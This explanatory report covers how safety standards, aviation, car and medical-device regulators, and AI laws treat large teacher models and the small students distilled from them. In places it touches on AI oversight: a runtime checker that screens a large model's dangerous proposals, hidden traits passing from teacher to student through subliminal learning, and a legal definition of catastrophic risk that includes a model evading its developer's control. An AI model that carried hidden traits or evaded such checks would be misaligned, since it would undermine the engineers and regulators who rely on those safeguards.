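A safety function brings a machine to a safe state or keeps it there, as emergency braking does. TR 5469 defines six usage levels based on how the AI relates to such a function. Most of the examples here are made up.

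| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make its decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, can't make its decisions automatically | A model that diagnoses faults in the brakes |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A teacher that labels data for the braking network |
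| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that can't | A teacher that labels data for the fault diagnosis |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A model that changes how often the car needs emergency braking |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A music recommender on a separate computer |

There are also three technology classes. AI belongs to class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards don't fully cover it but engineers can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. AI that meets neither condition belongs to class III.

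Engineers can apply existing standards to class I at every level. At levels A1 to C, they need further requirements for class II, and TR 5469 gives no adequate methods for class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes because the AI can't affect the safety function.

A model's class doesn't depend on size alone. Parameters that engineers set by hand can fall into class I, as can learned parameters that people have analysed and turned into validated engineering knowledge. The four-point checklist for cystic fibrosis might qualify for class I. A deep network is more likely to be in class II or III, even if the software libraries that run it are in class I. A decision tree isn't automatically in class I. TR 5469 warns that trees quickly become too complex to understand in real applications, as VIPER's largest tree did.

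### Where the four designs belong

TR 5469 doesn't classify these four designs, so this table is an interpretation. It assumes that the system performs a safety function and that the large model is in class III.

| Design | Usage level | Methods available |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | A1 | None known |
| Large model behind a conventional runtime checker | C or D | None known at C, existing standards at D |
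| Small model trained by a large one | Student A1, teacher B1 | Depends on the student's class, none known for the teacher |
| Small model trained without a teacher | A1 | Depends on the model's class |

Moving the large model into development changes its level only from A1 to B1, and there are no known methods for class III at either level. An assessor who followed the table strictly could therefore accept everything about the student model and still object to the teacher model.

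TR 5469 describes how a person can extract knowledge from an AI model and rewrite it as traditional software, which engineers can then treat like any other program. Distilling the teacher into an opaque network doesn't achieve this. According to the report, a simple linear student can be easier to explain, but other students help less, and even a reduced network has more parameters than people can trace to requirements.

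The runtime checker has a similar difficulty. A large model that often proposes dangerous actions makes the checker and backup act more often, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. Engineers could argue for level D by designing the checker as if every proposal were dangerous. The model could then never create more demand than planned, but the checker would need to be extremely reliable. If it examines 36,000 proposals an hour and may let through only one dangerous action in 100 million hours, it can fail at most about three times in $10^{13}$ checks.

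The boundary between levels C and D is open to dispute, even in a published example. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) present an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. An independent shutdown system with conventional logic stops the fuelling when there is enough hydrogen in the air to burn. They place the AI at level D because it can't interfere with the shutdown system. But its purpose is to let operators act early and avoid a shutdown, so it changes how often the ship needs one. Level C seems to fit better, and a class II system must meet extra requirements at that level.

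### A specification still in draft

TR 5469 only offers guidance, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will impose requirements. ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project on 6 May 2024 and registered the first part of a new version the same day. The comment period for the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, listed all three parts as still in progress in May, along with a new edition of IEC 61508. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft.

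The draft could eventually settle how assessors should treat a large model that trains a smaller one. The original project's scope included AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists an appendix to the draft on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

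### When a tool needs its own evidence

Development tools could introduce errors, so certifiers have long required evidence about a tool when engineers don't fully check its output. This is called tool qualification.

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. Engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to skip, shorten or automate a required step and don't verify what it produces. The evidence required depends on how critical the software is and what damage the tool could do. A tool that writes part of the flight software can insert an error, so for the most critical software it needs the highest qualification level, TQL-1, which takes about as much evidence as the flight software itself. A tool that only checks the software can miss an error but not insert one, so it needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5.

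Even a tool that could insert errors may not need qualification. A compiler, for example, translates source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, but engineers don't usually qualify it, because they test the compiled program.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars, uses the same idea. Engineers first ask whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or let one go undetected. If so, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or catch the error. If their confidence is high, the tool gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives level 2 and low confidence gives level 3, and both require evidence such as validation of the tool.

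The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to treat AI tools in much the same way. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without that verification, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

If a teacher model labels ten million images and a person needs five seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 13,900 hours, or seven years of full-time work. Checking a random sample is much faster, but finding no errors in 3,000 labels only shows that fewer than about one in 1,000 is wrong. The full set could still contain 10,000 wrong labels, and all of them could be on pictures of people in wheelchairs.

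### Tool, data source or part of the design

DO-330 and ISO 26262 predate the use of large language models as teachers and have no category for them. What follows is therefore interpretation.

If certifiers treat the teacher as a tool, it belongs with the tools that need the most evidence, because its labels can insert errors into the student. Nobody could realistically produce TQL-1 evidence for a large general-purpose model, because that would mean stating requirements for the model and tracing them through its development. Engineers would instead have to verify either the labels or the student itself, as they would verify a compiled program.

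Tests of the student model work well when engineers have an independent source of correct answers. For ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, they can compare the small networks with the original lookup table. For a network that processes camera images, nobody has a complete list of correct answers, so tests of the finished student can miss errors that came from the teacher.

Certifiers could instead treat the teacher as a source of data, like a company that hires people to label images. Engineers check human labellers' work, record where the labels came from and keep the test data separate, but they don't qualify the labellers as tools. TR 5469 recommends controls of this kind, covering where the data come from, who can change them and how good they are. It also suggests examining how each step of the training process could go wrong. For a teacher, the faults would include systematic mislabelling,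 a hidden trait and an unannounced change of version.

This is probably the most practical treatment, but it fits badly if the student starts from the teacher's parameters, because some of the large model is then part of the deployed system's design. Subliminal learning is also strongest when teacher and student share a starting point, so checking the labels would give less assurance than usual.

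Other kinds of teacher fit existing categories better. If a large model writes a program, certifiers can require the same reviews and tests as for a human programmer's code. If it simulates the world where engineers test the student, it is a verification tool, since a fault in it could hide an error in the student. Using one simulator for both training and testing is particularly risky, because the student may have learned to exploit faults in the simulator that the test would then miss.

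Certifiers already distinguish training software from deployed software. TR 5469 observes that developers train models with ordinary commercial or open-source software such as TensorFlow, which is hard to certify, and then convert them with a certified tool, TensorRT. That certification supports the claim that the deployed program computes what the trained network computes, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the right thing.

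### Aircraft

In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without labels. EASA will later extend them to reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect the general specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

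Read literally, the proposal's scope covers a small network that learns from a large model's labels, even if the large model is generative, because the small network uses supervised learning. The same network would fall outside the scope if it learned by reinforcement learning from a critic's scores. A generative model that runs on the aircraft would also fall outside it for now.

The proposal also sets limits that apply to models of any size. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying it will at first restrict how critical an AI system's task can be, and won't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Engineers have to retrain a model offline and put the new version through a documented change process. A frozen model can meet this condition whether it is small or large.

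The first approvals will probably be for AI that assists people. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, told Halldale that EASA doesn't expect to approve systems before 2035 if they share decisions with a crew or act alone under human supervision. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further and considers any "black box" unsuitable for safety-critical work on aircraft. Its objection applies to an opaque small model as much as to the large model that trained it.

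In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, which prepares for later rules. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, on AI that reasons from explicit knowledge, and on operations with no human present. The consultation ended on 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about the draft, reports that the draft would allow off-the-shelf models such as large language models, but only under strict limits on how critical their tasks are.

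According to the same essay, EASA also proposes that if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, it could lower the level of assurance it requires by one step, though never for the most catastrophic kinds of failure. This might help a large model that handles rare cases better than a small one, if its developer can measure the difference.

Aviation still lacks a finished industry standard for developing such systems. A joint European and American group is writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, and in June ELISA said publication was planned for the end of 2026. In a July 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to begin with lower-risk uses and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. That distinction favours a frozen model of any size.

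### Cars

Car makers have three main standards to combine. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera network that fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 fits AI into the ISO 26262 process by assigning safety requirements to the AI system as a whole.

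According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers derive those requirements partly from a description of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation. If a distilled student shows a weakness in operation, the cause might be the teacher, so engineers would need to trace the wrong answer back to the teacher's labels before they retrain the student.

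According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers data quality and the tools that support AI. A teacher model is therefore covered whether assessors call it a tool or a data source. The document may soon change, as ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) listed proposals in February 2026 for two new parts, one on definitions and one on general requirements.

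These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Binding rules mostly concern the vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply, sets requirements for cars that keep their lane automatically, including how they must brake and when they must hand control back to the driver. The UN's vehicle forum has since developed a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) from the manufacturer, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and reports from vehicles in service.

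An approval authority that follows these rules would ask for the same evidence whether the car ran a large teacher model or its small student. A manufacturer might find this evidence easier to supply for the student, for example because it can run many more simulated tests on the same computers.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, without needing federal approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigates defects afterwards. States can also require permits, as California does for driverless cars. Waymo issued recalls and lost its freeway permission in California because of what its cars did on the road, and cars running a different model would have faced the same response if they had driven the same way.

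### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including many kinds of software, before they are sold in the United States. In January 2025, it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, in which it asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, test the model on data independent of the development data, and report results for relevant groups of patients.

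Manufacturers also have to explain how they established the reference standard, the answers treated as correct in the test. For a cancer detector, these might come from biopsies, patients' later health or a panel of radiologists whose qualifications the manufacturer describes. This approach doesn't clearly rule out training a student on a large model's labels. Using the same model's labels as the reference standard would be much harder to defend, because errors the student learned from its teacher would be scored as correct, as in the earlier hospital example.

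The FDA also lets manufacturers plan changes in advance. In December 2024, it issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will make and test each change, and what risks the change could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

For instance, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a student on images from a new scanner and release it only if it still finds at least 95% of cancers in a fixed test set. Replacing the teacher at the same time might change the student in ways the plan doesn't cover, so the manufacturer should include the replacement in the plan or expect to need a new review. If the device depends on a large model that another company runs, the vendor could update that model without following the plan.

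The FDA has already authorised a device built on a large general model. In October 2023, the agency said on its public list of AI-enabled devices that none of them used generative AI or ran on a large language model. In early 2025, it cleared Aidoc software that flags suspected rib fractures on CT scans. The software uses Aidoc's foundation model CARE1, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. It alerts radiologists to urgent scans and leaves the diagnosis to them. The clearance shows that a manufacturer doesn't always have to distil a large model into a small one to get a device cleared, at least for a narrow task where a doctor still reads every scan.

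### What small size is worth to a certifier

A small model has to meet the same safety target as a large one. Under TR 5469, the required level of safety does not depend on whether a system contains AI. IEC 61508 defines four levels. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest allows less than one in 100 million hours.

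Engineers can use the rule of three to show that a system meets the lowest level after 300,000 hours of failure-free testing, which a thousand copies could complete in under two weeks. The highest level would take those thousand copies 34 years. A large model can therefore reach the lower levels on test results, but engineers need other evidence for the higher ones. A small model with a few meaningful inputs has an advantage there, because engineers can prove properties of it, as they have for ACAS Xu, or run it fast enough to test far more cases.

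Engineers who follow DO-178C have to show that the software always finishes in time and never runs out of memory. A simple network does the same arithmetic for every input, so its longest running time is quite easy to work out. A large model that writes out its reasoning may need 50 words for one scene and 500 for another. Engineers can cap the length, but the model may then have to act before it has finished reasoning.

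EASA wants developers to show that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate. A team that trains a small model only on its own recordings can list every example. This is impractical for a team that deploys a large general model, because the model learned from an enormous collection of text and images that the team may never have seen. With a distilled student, engineers can list every input and show that the inputs include enough fog, night driving and roadworks, but they can't trace the labels back to the teacher's training data. To accept the student, a certifier has to rely on independent checks of those labels.

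## How AI laws treat distilled models and their teachers

Some places now have laws about AI in general, in addition to the rules for aircraft, cars and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The rules for systems, which matter most for a deployed student, depend on what people use the system for. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for a large teacher, depend mainly on how much computation went into training the model and how wide a range of tasks it can do.

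### The deployed system

The Act lists uses that make a system "high-risk", such as running critical infrastructure. A system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the full high-risk rules apply directly to medical devices, while for cars, aircraft and trains the Act mostly leaves it to each sector's own law to include similar requirements. A small network that reads hospital scans will therefore have to meet the Act's requirements, but one that drives a car will have to meet them only as far as EU vehicle law adopts them.

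These duties don't depend on the model's size or on whether it had a teacher, but the teacher matters because it is part of the history of the student's training data. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's rules on data, which cover where the data came from, how the provider (the company responsible for the system) labelled and cleaned them, and what it assumed they measure. For example, a company that trains a student on a teacher's scan labels assumes that a patient is healthy if the teacher labelled the scan healthy. In the earlier hospital example, that assumption was false for 200 patients whose disease appeared as a faint shadow.

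The provider also has to write technical documentation. According to VDE, a German engineering association, this includes the origin of the data, the labelling procedure and a record of versions. Engineers need a record of teacher versions to trace hidden traits, and that record would also meet part of this requirement.

If builders don't train a model on data, the data rules apply only to their test sets. This limit might cover a program that a large model wrote, if the program counts as AI. Its provider would have no training data to document, although the large model could still have put errors into the code.

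### What a teacher's supplier owes

A device maker that rents its teacher model from another company can't document everything alone. Article 25(4) of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool or service "used or integrated" in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes this as a general duty on suppliers of inputs, including models.

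The duty may not cover a teacher, because the teacher isn't in the finished system. But a passage in the Act's introduction, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 88*, supports a broad reading because it mentions tools and services supplied for training, retraining and testing models. On that reading, a device maker could ask the teacher's supplier about known weaknesses on particular groups of patients and request notice before the teacher changes.

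A separate rule requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to integrate the model into their systems. A company that only collects the model's answers doesn't integrate the model, and so may have no right to that documentation and would depend on Article 25(4).

### The changes of July 2026

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components.

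A type of system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. Suppose a company starts selling a scan-reading student in July 2028 and retrains it a year later on labels from a new teacher. The company could argue that the network's design is the same, but a regulator could reply that the new labels have changed how it makes decisions.

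The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety doesn't qualify. But any component whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever its purpose. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, calling a component a "performance optimiser" doesn't stop it from counting as a safety component if it could realistically fail in a way that creates a physical hazard.

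This matters for a large model behind a runtime checker. Mayer Brown reports that the draft guidelines count supervising another system as a safety function, so a checker that uses AI would be a safety component. The large model is harder to classify. Suppose it controls the morphine pump described earlier, behind a dose limiter. The manufacturer could argue that the model's failure endangers nobody, although it could leave a patient in severe pain. A student that controlled the pump without a limiter would clearly be a safety component.

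The third change moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft. A factory robot's AI will come under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of directly under the AI Act. The Commission has to add matching requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, so the change shouldn't reduce protection.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must then document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

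The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations in total. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them, and it can fine providers of these models from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

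For the lower threshold, providers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters, but for the higher one they count nearly all the computation that improved the model's abilities, including computation used to generate training data.

Take a student with 1 billion parameters that learns from a trillion tokens written by a teacher with 500 billion. The guidelines give an approximate formula for the cost of training a language model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens:

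$$C\approx 6PD=6\times10^{9}\times10^{12}=6\times10^{21}$$

Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. The teacher, with 500 billion parameters, therefore uses about $2\times(5\times10^{11})\times10^{12}=10^{24}$ operations to write a trillion tokens. If the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about $4.5\times10^{25}$ operations.

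| Computation | Operations | Counts towards $10^{23}$ | Counts towards $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | $6\times10^{21}$ | Yes | Yes |
| Writing the text, if it stays private | $10^{24}$ | No | Yes |
| Writing the text, if anyone can get it | $10^{24}$ | No | No |
| Training the teacher | $4.5\times10^{25}$ | No | No |

The student reaches 6% of the lower threshold, so it normally isn't a general-purpose model. If the text is private, the student's total for the higher threshold is $1.006\times10^{24}$, about a tenth of the limit. Text that the developer discards also counts, so if the teacher wrote ten trillion tokens and the developer kept the best trillion, the total would be just over the limit of $10^{25}$. Even then, the student normally wouldn't be a systemic-risk model, because that category only includes general-purpose models.

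A very small language model could pass both thresholds if it were trained on enough text. If a student with a billion parameters learned from 17 trillion private tokens, its own training would take just over $10^{23}$ operations, and the total would be about $1.7\times10^{25}$. The Act would then presume that the student was among the most advanced models in the world, though the provider could contest this by showing that the model's abilities are modest.

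Paragraph 122 of the guidelines lists the training of a "parent model" for distillation among the things that developers need not count. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that developers of distilled models should count the computation that created the original model. On that reading, the total for the student in the example would include the teacher's $4.5\times10^{25}$ operations and pass both thresholds at once.

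The summary is more accurate for a student that starts from the teacher's parameters. When developers calculate a model's total computation for the higher threshold, they must include the computation that trained any existing parameters they build into it. Starting a student from new random parameters therefore excludes the teacher's training from the total, and also makes hidden traits less likely to pass from teacher to student.

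If a company distils its own large chatbot into a small one, the European Commission might treat the two as one model. The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, and it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### Why a driving model falls outside

A network that outputs only trajectories isn't a general-purpose model, however much computation was used to train it, because it can't generate language, images or video and does only one kind of task. The guidelines give similar examples, including chess and weather models that each took $10^{24}$ operations to train.

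A driving model that also writes explanations is harder to classify because it generates text. Its provider would have to rely on the exception for narrow models, which the guidelines illustrate with a system that only transcribes speech. The case for that exception weakens as the model can answer more kinds of questions.

A model that falls outside the rules for general-purpose models isn't necessarily low-risk. Those rules cover models that many companies build on and that could cause harm on a large scale. The rules on how a system is used cover the danger from a single company's braking network.

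### New York changes its mind

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered distilled models explicitly. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to "frontier models" that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, and to any model distilled from one of these. In March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that removed both the cost threshold and the distillation provision.

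The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a frontier model is almost the same as the one in California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 and doesn't mention distillation either. Both laws cover foundation models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training the student in the example took less than a sixteen-thousandth of that number.

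There is a good argument for the original version. Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability for a fraction of the computation, so a law based only on computation can fail to cover a small model with dangerous knowledge. A developer could keep its frontier model private, sell a distilled version that is nearly as capable, and never publish a safety report on the version people use.

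The argument for the amendment is that being trained by a frontier model is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. Taken literally, the original definition would have covered a network that learned only to brake for pedestrians, as long as its teacher was large enough. The law's main duties fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for models covered by the definition, so a start-up with one inexpensive distilled model would probably have been exempt. But a large AI company would have had to meet those duties for a braking network, even though the network couldn't help anyone build a weapon. It would also have been hard to decide which models counted as distilled, since many developers train on public text, some of it written by frontier models.

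A law could avoid both problems by applying to distilled models based on tests of what they can do. It would then cover a small model with expert knowledge of weapons but not the braking network. But the law would need agreed tests, and developers can't be sure how a model will score before they train it, although they can estimate the training computation in advance.

The EU's approach is a compromise that counts the computation a teacher does for a particular student but not the computation used to train the teacher. This helps small developers, who seldom know how much computation went into training a teacher they rent. It also produces odd results, such as publishing the teacher's text lowering the student's total by $10^{24}$ operations without changing the student.

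### A teacher that nobody sells

A company can keep a large teacher in-house and use it only to train students. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. However, the Commission's guidelines treat a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others.

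Whether training a student counts as such a process is debatable. If a company uses the teacher once to label scans and then switches it off, the teacher looks like part of development. If the teacher checks the deployed student's decisions every week and supplies new labels for retraining, the product depends on it continuously. Even then, the rules apply only if the teacher is general-purpose, and a large model that can only drive probably isn't.

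The American laws cover a private teacher more clearly in one respect. Cooley reports that both states require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send regulators summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are normally due every three months, whether or not the company ever sells the model.

But "catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A teacher model that mislabels people in wheelchairs could lead to many deaths in separate crashes without meeting this definition.

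The gap is therefore widest for a company that trains a student driving model with its own private, driving-only teacher. The student isn't a general-purpose or frontier model, the teacher probably isn't either, and the AI Act's data rules don't apply directly to cars. Only vehicle regulators are left to ask about the teacher, and they could do so without measuring computation. From 2028, the Act will require records of where the labels came from and what the company assumed about them for AI used on hospital scans. Vehicle regulators could require the same records.
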